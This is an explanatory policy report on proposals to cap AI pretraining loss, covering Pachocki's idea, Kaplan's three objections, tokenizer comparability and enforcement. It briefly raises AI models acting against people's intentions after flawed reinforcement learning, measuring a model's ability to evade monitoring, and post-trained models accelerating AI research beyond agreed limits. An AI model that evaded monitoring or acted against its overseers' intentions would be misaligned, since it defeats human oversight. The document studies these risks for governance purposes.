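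Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know which ones. Pachocki, as quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), proposes that developers agree on a first limit based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross it until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning, and would then set the next limit.

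A limit on pretraining loss doesn't loosen as pretraining becomes more efficient. Better methods let a developer reach the permitted loss with fewer operations, but the developer still may not go below it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who called loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency.

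Developers can also track loss while a model is training and predict it from smaller runs. They could therefore stop before crossing the limit.

### Why one company's loss is hard to compare with another's

Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, which changes the loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 130 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 per token, while another splits it into 180 tokens and has a loss of 0.65. Both have a total loss of 117, so they predict the passage equally well, but only the second would violate a rule against losses below 0.70 per token.

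Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic look closer to the limit. Regulators could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but they would also need to test all models on the same text. Each company currently uses its own text, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that, according to Kaplan, outsiders can compare only how fast the companies' losses fall, not the losses themselves.

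The measurements may also be less reliable than they look. OpenAI acknowledges it tested its models on only a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden acceleration may be partly an artifact of the measurement, although the blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely.

### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's disclosure but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not show what a model learns later, through reinforcement learning. In the data oaoage lists, Kaplan compares the loss of seven models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

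| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal across the three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The same gap was larger across OpenAI's models from 2023 to late 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, although it was far more capable. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on pretraining scale would fit poorly once developers relied on other methods.

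Capability progress has also not sped up in 2026 as sharply as loss has fallen. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR researchers, which is that models also differ in how well they use additional tokens to work through a problem. Improving this skill can raise test scores even if loss hardly changes. If so, the limit would miss part of what makes models more useful and might react strongly to changes that matter less.

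Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. Changing the training setup or test format could be enough, and would take almost no resources. Auditors would therefore need access to the training methods and data, not just the loss.

The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if they could no longer improve pretraining. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan thinks this could make models more likely to act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of environments, or sets of practice tasks, for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. That evidence makes the concern plausible, but it doesn't show how much more reinforcement learning a limit would lead companies to do. They already have strong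 reasons to do as much as they can.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures could accompany Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using a new frontier model to develop stronger ones. Greater efficiency would not shorten the wait, but it could make each new model a larger advance over the last.

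### Why an incomplete limit might still help

Larsen and colleagues consider a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, though less effective than other ways of slowing AI. The limit leaves a gap for reinforcement learning, but they think it would be harmful only if companies or governments adopted it in place of something better. They expect it to make other measures more likely, because a first shared standard could later include them.

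They also think companies would be fairly easy to compare, since a third party could prepare one test for everyone. Auditors would probably notice blatant manipulation, and developers could revise the standard as they learned. But some cases would be unclear, for instance if a company switched from training its models to predict the next token to training them on a different task. Pachocki did not say who would settle such disputes.

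However, a limit on loss could fail, mainly because of improvements in later training. Today's pretrained models may already be good enough that further training alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build even more capable systems without anyone crossing the limit. Larsen and colleagues take this risk seriously enough that they would not rely on the limit for a lasting slowdown.

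### What a tenfold efficiency gain does to each limit

The table compares the effects of a tenfold gain in pretraining efficiency under the proposals in this section and under an ordinary cap on operations.

| Limit | Effect of the tenfold gain | Better training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations per run | Developers can do what takes 10^27 today | Allowed within the total |
| 15% of compute for capabilities research | The same compute supports larger effective training runs and more experiments | Uses up part of the 15% |
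| MIRI's draft | If the gain happens despite the ban, 10^24 operations can do what takes 10^25 today | Restricted by the ban and the list of approved methods |
| Pretraining loss | Developers reach the limit with a tenth of the operations but may not go below it | Unrestricted |

The cap on research compute and MIRI's draft are meant to delay the tenfold efficiency gain, but both become less effective once it arrives. The limit on loss would still restrict pretraining, but it would be harder to enforce because a secret project would need only about a tenth as many chips to cross it. Regulators would no longer have to keep changing the limit, but they would still have to look for smaller and smaller projects.

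The limit on loss would also need something like the disclosures Larsen and Dean propose. An auditor can test only the models a company declares, so a company could appear to obey the limit while training a better model on chips it reported as serving customers.
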